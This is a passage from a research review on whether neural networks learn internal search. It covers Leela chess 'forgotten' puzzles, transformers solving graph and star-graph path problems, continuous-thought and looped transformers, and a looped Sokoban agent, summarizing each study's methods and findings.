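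In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek asked whether Leela plays the moves that its look-ahead supports. To find the move Leela would choose after each layer, they switched off what all later layers add and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. Playing strength rose from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the last.

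In many puzzles, Leela ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Filters like those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The filters kept a puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of its own later moves once the right earlier moves had been played, which shows that it could handle the continuation. The same filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, so forgetting is not rare among hard positions.

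The right move might rank first at some layer by luck, so the researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe found it in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The head that carries information back still worked. Zeroing that head's one key number displaced the right move in 29.9% of the puzzles where look-ahead was present and the move still led at the next-to-last layer. In the others, the right move must have had further support, perhaps from other heads or from rules of thumb.

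Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play, and tested this with formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and the threats each side faces. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, while later layers gave more weight to safety.

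To test whether this caution causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering at the best layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than random changes did.

This is good evidence that caution contributes, but steering did more than restore lost solutions. With steering, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in the general set and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles it had not got right at any layer. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so making the network generally bolder should help even where it had not already found the answer. The researchers have not worked out how the late layers produce the preference.

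They did rule out one simple explanation, that training had rewarded the safer moves. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. The loss would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had occurred in training, which they probably hadn't. Caution helps in most games but overrides the right answer in some unusual ones. The last layer, where much of the forgetting happens, still adds almost 600 rating points to the network's play.

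### Predicting moves from a known algorithm

Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that Leela solved, because they needed to know which future moves to look for. This was reasonable, but it meant that look-ahead and output always agreed in their data. Someone who concluded from those results that look-ahead determines Leela's play would expect Leela to play the winning move in the forgotten puzzles, but it does so in none of them.

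In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose. A tester who saw only the final moves would make the opposite mistake and conclude that Leela can't find the solutions to these puzzles.

To predict behaviour, a researcher therefore also has to find out what else affects the network's output, and test the network in positions where the algorithm and these other influences favour different moves. Behaviour also depends on the program around the network. Given enough search, the complete Leela program finds the forgotten solutions, although the network's last layer makes this take longer. A program that plays directly from the network's output has no search to correct it.

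## When does a transformer learn to search a graph in a single pass?

Researchers use graph problems to control how many steps ahead a network must look and how much it can rely on familiar patterns, because nobody can say exactly how much of either a chess puzzle involves. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by links, called edges. The network receives a list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and has to output the next node on a path to the goal. If it has to answer without writing out any steps, it must find the path within a single forward pass.

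Researchers can set the exact number of edges between start and goal. They can also remove most shortcuts by randomly renaming the nodes in every puzzle and shuffling the list, so that neither a node's name nor its place in the list gives a clue to its position in the graph. Memorizing answers helps little because a computer can generate unlimited new puzzles.

### Eight edges in eight rounds or three

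Suppose eight edges form a chain of nine nodes, from A to I. One way to connect the ends is to start at I, find the edge that ends there, move back to H, and repeat until you reach A. Each round covers one edge, so this takes eight rounds.

A faster way is to merge known paths. Each edge starts as a known path of length one. The first round joins A–B and B–C into A–C, and likewise produces C–E, E–G and G–I. The second round produces A–E and E–I, and the third produces A–I. The length doubles every round, so ten rounds would cover 1,024 edges. This method needs more storage and more parallel work, because it builds paths all over the graph, including many irrelevant ones.

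Merging suits a transformer because it needs few layers and can use every input position at once. With one round per layer, an eight-layer network could follow eight edges one at a time, or 256 by merging.

### Climbing a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths through trees, which are graphs that branch out from a root and never rejoin. For each 16-node tree, the network had to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf, one node at a time. At each fork only one branch leads to the goal, so the network has to look ahead before it writes the next node. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

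The network mostly uses the slow procedure. Its first layer stores both nodes of each edge at one position. The network then starts at the goal and follows edges backward, one per layer, for up to five edges. In each of these layers, an attention head finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node where that edge starts.

If the head in layer four supplies only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. The researchers tested this by swapping the outputs between such trees, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This test is stricter than ordinary activation patching because it checks what an activation represents as well as whether it affects the network's output.

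For longer paths, the network also traces back from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions that hold nothing it still needs, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that replacing the stored paths had no effect for goals up to four edges away, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The last two layers add a heuristic, which the network uses when it has too few layers to finish tracing the path. The heuristic favours children of the current node that are not leaves, since most leaves are dead ends.

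Climbing the tree from the goal is look-ahead, but it hardly counts as search, because each node has only one parent and the network never has to choose between candidates. The analysis also covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves towards the root, although the network trained on shuffled lists.

### An internal map of the maze

The maze project announced in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* aimed to find search, but its first results concerned how the network represented mazes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could reconstruct an entire maze from the activations at a single position. The network had also learned codes for squares that reflected their locations, although its input named each square with an unrelated symbol. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*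 (2026) adds, in its review of this work, that some attention heads specialize in linking neighbouring squares.

Attempts to edit the network's map of the maze by changing activations along the probes' directions had failed. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2024) therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They found features for individual connections in the maze and evidence that the network uses them. In some networks, the earlier edits had failed because they also disturbed a feature for the semicolons between connections, not because the network did not use its map.

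None of this shows how the networks choose a route, since a network could use either heuristics or search with an internal map. The project's first training mazes had exactly one route between any two squares, so a network could trace back from the target without comparing routes.

### Merging paths, with the right training data

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs whose edges point one way and whose paths can split and rejoin. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a search must take from the start before it can identify the right path. Lookahead is the length of the right path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter, because a search can also succeed by ruling out every wrong path.

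In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs did badly on deeper puzzles, even at depths that occasionally appeared in its training. The researchers then built a "balanced" set, in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and rules of thumb did not help. An otherwise identical six-layer network, trained on 883 million of these examples with up to 41 nodes each, was almost perfect on balanced, random and star-shaped graphs.

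To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, then checked which parts of the input those weights depended on. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. This is the three-round procedure from the example, running from every node at once. The researchers counted a puzzle as explained only if every node on the correct path reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges. By this standard, merging explained almost all the puzzles they examined in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

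The network often merged shorter paths than it could have. It had more layers than it needed, so it could solve the training examples without merging the longest available paths. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none larger.

Path merging is closer to search than climbing a tree is, because it follows many branches and keeps one that reaches the goal. The network represents whether a node can reach the goal, but the algorithm does not rank successful paths against each other.

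Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. With graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger networks reached a partial solution sooner, but network size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed for a full solution. Networks that wrote out their search step by step needed only a few layers, but also struggled as graphs grew. All of these networks were small, so much larger ones might behave differently.

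Scale does help on some graphs. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each network on yes-or-no questions about whether one node can reach another in a single fixed graph, so the network had to store the graph in its weights. Bigger networks did better on grids. In a grid whose edges all point right or up, one node can reach another exactly when the second is no further left and no lower. A network can therefore use a correct shortcut, learning two coordinates for each node and comparing them without following any path. Extra size helped much less on sets of separate chains, which have no such simple coordinates.

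### Training graphs that are too deep

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculated how far across a graph a network with a given number of layers can reach. They write the graph as a table A, with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. The power Aᵏ has a positive entry for exactly the pairs of nodes at most k edges apart.

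In their simplified transformer, an attention layer can multiply together three copies of its input. The first layer turns A into A³, the second turns that into A⁹, and L layers reach a distance of 3ᴸ. Because attention joins three stretches at a time instead of two, two layers are enough for the chain of eight edges. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues proved that L layers can handle every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, and that if the weights are not negative, L layers fail on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. Trained networks with two and three layers were reliable up to distances of 9 and 27.

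A transformer that can express an algorithm won't necessarily learn it in training. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though the greatest distance in these graphs is nine, a distance the model is able to handle. It had learned to count edges instead of searching, and to treat two nodes as probably connected if both had many neighbours.

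The cause is pairs of nodes that are connected but too far apart for the network. For these pairs, the matrix algorithm outputs "no" when the right answer is "yes", so only the counting rule can reduce the error, and training strengthens it. On graphs within the network's reach, training weakens the counting rule and strengthens the matrix algorithm. Ye and colleagues proved this for the simplified design, under a symmetry condition that trained networks approximately met. When they removed graphs beyond the network's reach from the training data, ordinary transformers learned the algorithm too.

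Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that varied environments favour search. These results support that prediction, but variety seems to help only if it covers a range of depths that the network can reach. Saparov's networks failed when deep puzzles were too rare in training, and Ye's learned a shortcut when too many puzzles were deeper than their layers could handle.

### Star graphs

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a graph in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central start node, with the goal at the end of one of them. The only hard decision for a network is which arm to take. The arms look the same near the centre, so the network can pick the right one only by tracing a connection all the way to the goal. Tracing back from the goal is easy because only one path leads to the start.

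Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the whole path from the centre outwards. In standard training, the network is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one. Once it has the first node on the arm, it can find each later node by looking up a single edge. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Only the first node requires looking ahead, and the networks chose it at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. This happened with transformers, even a pretrained GPT-2, and with Mamba, a recurrent design.

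Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) shows the order in which a network learns the parts of the answer. The network first learns to write the start and the goal, whose places in the answer never change, and then the nodes it can look up. It memorizes the training graphs, but on new graphs it never chooses the correct arm more often than chance.

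Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to a lack of partial credit. Suppose choosing the right arm takes four lookups in a row, and the network could perform any of ten operations at each step. Only one of the 10,000 possible combinations works. A network with three correct steps scores no better than a network with none, so training can't approach the solution gradually. The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards from the goal.

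The cheat is only part of the explanation. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that a network needs easier parts of the task to practise on. If training hides some of the earlier nodes, the network has to find a node near the goal by tracing back only a step or two, and can then build up to longer traces. Hiding nodes made the task learnable, though success was rarer with longer arms or more of them.

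### How deep a strategy can training discover?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the cheat by asking only for the first node on the arm that leads to the goal. They trained each network on star graphs of a single depth, where depth is the number of nodes on each arm, not counting the centre. They left out depth two, which needs only one lookup from the goal.

Random guessing is right more often when there are fewer arms, so they converted accuracy into a skill score. With k arms,

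skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect play. With two arms, for example, an accuracy of 75% is a skill of 0.5. A model passed a given depth if, for at least one of five numbers of arms, it did so well that guessing would match it less than once in 100,000 tries.

| Model | Method | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | trained from scratch | 3 |
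| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | prompt without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | prompt with three examples | 7 |

Increasing the small transformer's layers from eight to 16 or 32 did not get it past depth three, and neither did adding attention heads or widening the layers. The large models' advantage was mainly in breadth. At depth three, the small transformer failed with ten arms, while all the fine-tuned language models handled ten easily. Total graph size was not the obstacle, since GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two arms of depth six but solved a 31-node graph with ten arms of depth three.

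Networks typically learned first to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing an arm, although the small transformer did not learn even this with ten arms. After that, a network either jumped to almost perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it ended up memorizing its training graphs. Near the limit, the outcome seems to depend partly on luck. Qwen 3-32B solved depth five with four or five arms, but not with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o solved it with every number of arms except four.

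OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it, with its hidden reasoning switched off. They regard its figure of seven as a lower bound on what it could learn through training, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting in the other models. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and its result does not set a limit for later models.

In the small transformer, attention patterns suggest that successful networks work backwards from the goal. With three or more arms, they gave the right arm much more attention than an even spread would, starting at the goal in early layers and moving towards the centre in later ones. Networks that failed spread their attention evenly. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than interventions, but the fine-tuned models' mistakes support the same explanation. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-7B on deeper graphs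 than it had trained on, 95% of its errors named a node on the right arm, but too far out. A model that had learned to go back a fixed number of steps would make this mistake. Going back two steps from the end reaches the first node on a three-node arm, but only the second on a four-node arm.

### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

The larger models generalized beyond their training depth. After training only on depth five, the best of them still did better than chance at depth eight, though one passage in the paper puts GPT-4o four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine. Language models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight did no better than chance, so the models could carry out a strategy at depths where they could not discover it through training.

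Two further experiments separate discovering the search strategy from carrying it out. When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write out every step back from the goal, the models learned within about 20 training updates and remained almost perfect at depth 20. The researchers also taught the small transformer to write these steps, then removed them from its training answers one at a time so that it had to do more of the work internally. With two arms, it reached depth six, twice the depth it had discovered unaided. With three or more arms, it still failed beyond depth three, so some limits on carrying out the strategy remained even after the method removed the problem of discovering it.

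This distinction helps reconcile the earlier findings. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure, but their closest analysis of the first choice used arms with four nodes beyond the centre, as did Frydenlund's smallest graphs. The small transformer of Xu and colleagues also fails at that depth. Its success at depth three is on an easier case, so it doesn't contradict the reported failure.

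Xu and colleagues attribute the success of Saparov and colleagues at much greater depths to their mix of shallow and deep puzzles. A network can learn a single lookup from the shallow puzzles, then only has to repeat it for each further step of depth. But the experiments also differed in what each position could see. Saparov's main networks let every position draw on the whole input, while those of Xu and colleagues let each position draw only on earlier ones. Frydenlund found that this restriction accounts for part of the difficulty, because the task became learnable when each arm's edges appeared in order. Saparov's networks also saw far more examples, though Frydenlund's still failed at a single fixed depth after 100 million. The comparison within one model, which fails when trained at depth six but succeeds there after training at depth five, is therefore cleaner evidence for the role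 of discovery. Training the small transformer of Xu and colleagues on mixed depths, with nothing else changed, would directly test whether the mix matters.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models may have to write out complex reasoning, which would let people monitor it. But the solution to their task is unusually hard to discover, because star graphs remove the partial clues that could help training. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so it may offer practice at a range of difficulties, which their experiments left out.

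### What theorists have proved

The proof by Ye and colleagues concerns computation within a single pass, while most other proofs that transformers learn graph search concern networks that spread the computation over many steps. For example, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues and shows that one layer is enough if the network can first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

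General graphs are harder because they contain loops and dead ends. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up to try another. The paper proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out such a search, including the backward moves. Ma and Sojoudi trained the network on a single small graph with its nodes renamed in every possible way, and it generalized to all directed graphs with the same number of nodes. They fixed the first layer in advance and trained only part of the second.

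Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers and suitable weights can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, or nine steps for six layers. They did not prove that training would find those weights.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for an agent that explores a tree, observing only its current node and earning a reward only at the goal. The agent searches by moving through the tree rather than inside one forward pass. It trains first on trees of depth one, where it learns to back out of a wrong leaf and not to repeat a move. On trees of depth two, it learns to back out of a branch once it has tried everything there. These two stages teach it enough to search deeper trees, so a graded curriculum can replace examples of correct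 searches. If the goal is more likely to lie in some branches than others, and training discounts later rewards, the agent learns to try the more likely branches first.

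## Do internal loops make learned search more likely?

Internal loops should make learned search more likely, as Hubinger and colleagues expected of recurrent networks in 2019. An ordinary transformer that searches a graph in a single forward pass needs a separate copy of the search step for each round of the search, and it has to learn each copy separately. A network that runs the same weights repeatedly, as the Sokoban network does with its ticks, needs to learn the step only once, and every round it runs in training improves the same weights. It can also run for more rounds than it did in training.

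### Three ways to add internal steps

A looped transformer sends its activations through a block of layers and then feeds the result back into the same block. If x stands for the activations and f for the block, each round computes

x_new = f(x)

either for a fixed number of rounds or until the output stops changing.

In continuous thought, the loop runs through the model's input instead. A language model normally converts its final activations into a token (a word or part of one) and takes that token as its next input, which discards everything in the activations except the choice of token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips this conversion and uses all the final activations as the next input.

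A pause token is a blank symbol placed between the question and the answer. It gives the network an extra position to compute at, but the network processes all the pause tokens in parallel, so they add no sequential steps. Continuous thoughts run one after another. In a four-layer network, information passes through four layers by the last of six pause tokens and 24 by the last of six continuous thoughts. Comparing the two can therefore show whether a benefit comes from looping or just from the extra positions.

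### One network, five versions

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch, using the same 400,000 problems and training budget for each. Each problem gives the edges of a graph as statements such as "A is B", along with a start node and two candidate nodes. The network must pick the candidate that can be reached from the start node. The right candidate was three to six hops (edges) away in training, and seven to twelve hops away in the tests.

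| Version | What comes before the answer | Accuracy at 3–6 hops | Accuracy at 7–12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing | lowest, and varied between runs | well below the latent versions |
| Pause token | six blanks | just below the latent versions | well below the latent versions |
| Chain of thought | a written proof | high, but falling with more hops | lowest |
| Full latent | six continuous thoughts, with the question still available | almost perfect | second highest |
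| Bottleneck latent | six continuous thoughts, which alone determine the answer | almost perfect | highest, by a small margin |

The latent versions never saw a worked solution, whereas the chain-of-thought version learned from the shortest proof of every answer.

Cheng and Zhang looked for shortcuts that the weaker versions might have learned. In the training graphs, the right candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. The researchers built pairs of problems by redirecting one or two irrelevant edges to either the right or the wrong candidate, which left the answer unchanged. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions, but affected the latent ones much less. It hardly affected the chain-of-thought version, but changing the number of edges at the start node's neighbours did. That version tended to step to the neighbour with few incoming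 and many outgoing edges.

The longer problems differ from the training problems in more than length, because a separate procedure generated them. In its graphs, both candidates have exactly one incoming edge, so a network that counts incoming edges would fail at any depth. The test therefore shows clearly which versions relied on this shortcut, but not how much greater depth alone would have hurt them.

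### A search step that the network reuses

Transplanting continuous thoughts between matched graphs provides evidence for an actual search. In the original graph, one chain of edges led from the start node to candidate A, and a separate chain led to candidate B. Cheng and Zhang swapped the destinations of two edges at the same depth, one on each chain, so that the start node led to B instead. The swap didn't change the names, the order of the statements or the number of edges at each node. They ran the network on both graphs, replaced one continuous thought in the original run with the matching one from the swapped run, and let the original run finish.

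If the network searches outward from the start, a swap near the start should affect early thoughts, and a deeper swap should affect only later ones. The bottleneck version showed this pattern, which was less clear in the full latent version and absent in the pause-token one. For swaps at depth four in eight-hop problems, transplanting the most effective thought made the bottleneck version choose the swapped answer 69.9 percentage points more often than usual. Its steps do not correspond exactly to hops, since six thoughts can cover twelve hops. Its accuracy also barely changed with five or seven thoughts instead of six.

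The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that do this. Its four layers contain 20 components: 16 attention heads and four blocks that process each position separately. The researchers replaced the components' outputs with averages, one component at a time, as long as the network still gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Eight components remained. On other problems with seven to twelve hops, this reduced network agreed with the full network in 90.9% of cases. Agreement was 55.8% when they kept eight random components instead, and 52.7% when they removed only the selected eight. Both figures are close to the 50% or so that unrelated networks would reach with two possible answers, so the eight components account for most of the network's choices.

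One attention head in the last layer matches the nodes reached so far against the left-hand sides of the statements and retrieves the right-hand sides, so given "A is B" it moves from A to B. The processing block in the same layer helps add the result to the next continuous thought, and three heads compare the current thought with the two candidates. Like path merging in an ordinary transformer, this procedure follows many branches and checks which candidate they reach, without ranking the routes. Unlike path merging, it uses the same components for every round.

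### Why written reasoning did worst

The chain-of-thought version has to begin its proof with the first edge of the route. To choose that edge reliably, it must compute which branch leads to the answer in a single pass through four layers. Networks face the same difficulty when they choose an arm of a star graph. The chain-of-thought version instead learned to choose by the number of edges at neighbouring nodes. It had difficulty recovering from a wrong first step, because shortest proofs contain no examples of turning back. It had also never written a proof of more than six steps.

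Large language models may not have these problems. They can learn from written reasoning that tries a branch, abandons it and tries another, so they don't have to choose correctly at the start. The form of the written steps matters too. Xu and colleagues trained language models to write the path through a star graph backwards from the goal, and the models did well even on long arms because there is only one way to go in that direction. Cheng and Zhang leave open whether their results hold for larger, pretrained models.

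### Continuous thoughts that make no difference

Hao and colleagues had made a stronger claim about a pretrained model. They trained GPT-2 to write out its reasoning about graphs, then replaced the written steps, one at a time, with continuous thoughts. When they decoded the thoughts, they found several possible next nodes at once, and the weight shifted towards nodes that lead to the goal. They interpreted this as breadth-first search.

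In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a control that had the same gradual training but used pause tokens instead of feedback. The control showed the same pattern. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come more from the training stages than from the loop.

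They also removed the continuous thoughts altogether, which hardly changed the accuracy on graph problems. This alone doesn't show that the thoughts were unused, because a network may manage without a component it normally uses. But when they fed the network a corrupted question and restored the original activations at the thought positions, the network still didn't give the original answer. On school arithmetic, however, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

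Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same indifference in four pretrained models on graph problems, but not in small networks trained from scratch with continuous thoughts:

| Network | Tested by | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | Aswal and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 with pause tokens, pretrained | Aswal and colleagues | 95.4% | 95.6% |
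| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 91.2% | 34.1% |

In the pretrained models, the final answer dominated the decoded thoughts from the beginning, as if the model had found it in one pass and then copied it into the later thoughts. In the networks trained from scratch, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node and some to its wrong neighbours, as one would expect if they held several branches at once. This required a wide network. Among networks with about 15 million weights each, a wide one with two layers reached 96.0%, while a narrow one with twelve layers reached 72.4% and gained almost nothing from its thoughts.

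These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and Zhang, whose networks also started from random weights. Cheng and Zhang extended the graph problems that Hao and colleagues introduced, and traced the shortcut in the number of incoming edges to the original method of generating graphs. The pretrained models may have used this shortcut to answer in a single pass, though nobody has checked. The clearest search appeared in the bottleneck version, which could answer only through its continuous thoughts. A loop makes a repeated procedure possible, but there is little pressure to learn one during training if something easier works.

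### What does each round of a loop do?

Looped transformers can't skip their loop, since all their activations pass through it. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps these models learn a task with a known sequence of steps. Each problem lists the edges of a closed ring of 16 nodes in random order and asks which node lies a given number of hops after a start node. They compared a four-layer block run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation with eight times as many weights.

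The learning rate sets the size of the weight changes in training. At the rate used for most experiments, the looped network learned to handle every distance up to 15 hops in all five runs, and the ordinary transformer in none. At about a third of that rate, the looped network succeeded in all five runs and the ordinary one in four. At a tenth, each succeeded in only one. So the ordinary transformer can learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates. On a ring of 32 nodes, one of three looped networks reached six hops, while the other two and all the ordinary ones reached at most one.

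The two designs also reach the answer differently. Using probes, the researchers found that the looped network works through the intermediate nodes in order, a few layers apart. In the ordinary network that had learned the task, they could read none of these nodes from most of the layers, and then nearly all of them appeared close together near the end. The researchers also transplanted activations from a run that had started elsewhere on the same ring. The looped network then completed the other run's walk, and in two of three trained networks it did so as early as the second round. Transplants between different rings gave the expected answer in only one network out of five, so the activations don't always hold just the current node in a form that carries over to another ring.

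A ring has no branches, so this is evidence that loops help a network learn to repeat a step, which search requires, but not that they produce search. A round also doesn't always correspond to one step. Networks with many rounds mostly moved one hop per round, while networks with only four rounds moved several. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that a single looped network could advance one node per round on some walks and two on others. They then froze the weights of another network, trained on the same task with six rounds instead of eight, and trained a linear adjustment to the activations entering one extra round. One adjustment made the network move one further hop in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it, and another made it move two hops in 98.2%. The adjustment acts on each position separately and so can't read the graph, which means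 the frozen layers could already take either step. A round's effect therefore depends on the activations that enter it as well as on the shared weights.

### Mazes larger than those in training

A network that has learned one reusable step should be able to solve bigger problems by running for longer. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia et al., 2021) tested this idea with recurrent networks that trained on easy problems and then ran for more rounds on harder ones. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al.) later examined DT-Net, one of the most successful of these networks. DT-Net had trained only on 9×9 mazes, but it solved every test maze up to 99×99 when run for 3,000 rounds.

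The network also failed when mazes changed in ways other than size. In all its training mazes, the start square had a single exit and only one route connected any two points. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start square to have several exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. When they added loops to the corridors, accuracy fell steeply, and extra rounds did not help.

The failures on loops indicate that DT-Net had learned to fill dead ends, a method that can't remove a loop because a loop has no dead end. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reported the same method in a network of the same design, though its evidence came from a single maze. Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net's output with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, and the two agreed on 98.8% of them, including cases where both were wrong. But dead-end filling works perfectly from a start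 square with several exits, so DT-Net had learned only an approximation of it.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned the wrong goal. A simpler explanation is that it learned a procedure that was sufficient for its training mazes. They also retrained the networks on mazes with some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm. More variety in training made the networks more widely useful without giving them a cleaner search procedure, which complicates the 2019 prediction that variety favours search.

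### Looped language models

Researchers have also built loops into language models, where nobody knows what the correct intermediate steps would be. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models, mainly on school arithmetic problems. In three, the activations soon settled into a fixed cycle, and each layer then produced nearly the same output on every pass through the loop. In the fourth, Ouro, the activations kept drifting. In most of the models, each pass also repeated the stages that an ordinary language model goes through once, from mixing information between words to refining the prediction of the next word.

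Settling doesn't rule out a search, because a finished search has nothing left to change. Settling isn't needed for success either. On most mazes, DT-Net ended up alternating endlessly between two states and still gave the right answer. The repeated stages are stronger evidence against search, since they look like several passes of ordinary processing rather than successive steps of a plan. However, these measurements are too coarse to exclude a search in a small part of the network. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that their networks learned orderly steps partly because their task, unlike ordinary text, has one correct node at every step and includes every distance in training.

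The computation needed for training also limits how many rounds such models use. Looping a model N times multiplies that computation by about N, and Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Loop the Loopies!* that using the same computation to train a larger model has usually worked better. Their Loopie model, with 20 billion weights, outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-weight model that took about as long to train. It runs each layer only twice before moving to the next, which leaves little room for a long repeated procedure. In the ring experiments, no network with fewer than three rounds learned the task at the main learning rate.

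### A looped agent

Reinforcement learning rewards planning in a looped network more directly. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on Sokoban that runs one transformer block up to 16 times before each move, stopping once its move probabilities hardly change between rounds. It solved about twice as many levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many weights. On 20 robot-manipulation tasks, most of which need less planning, the two had similar average success rates (69.7% and 68.5%). The looped agent also beat a DRC(3,3) that lacked its usual memory between moves, so this result doesn't show that the looped agent is better than the original Sokoban network.

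The agent used more rounds when it had more to work out. In levels it solved, the average rose from about six rounds with one push remaining to more than ten with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, the number of rounds had no clear relation to the number of pushes needed. A version that always ran 16 rounds did no better, so stopping early saved time without reducing the success rate.

Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to read the pushes of an optimal solution from the agent's activations. Between the first round and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth, so most of the extra computation went into the next few pushes. The DRC's plan also improves when it has more time, but the evidence that this agent uses its plan is weaker, because Rusch and colleagues did not edit the decoded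 pushes to see whether the agent's moves would change.

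## Do sequence models learn to run a learning algorithm inside themselves?

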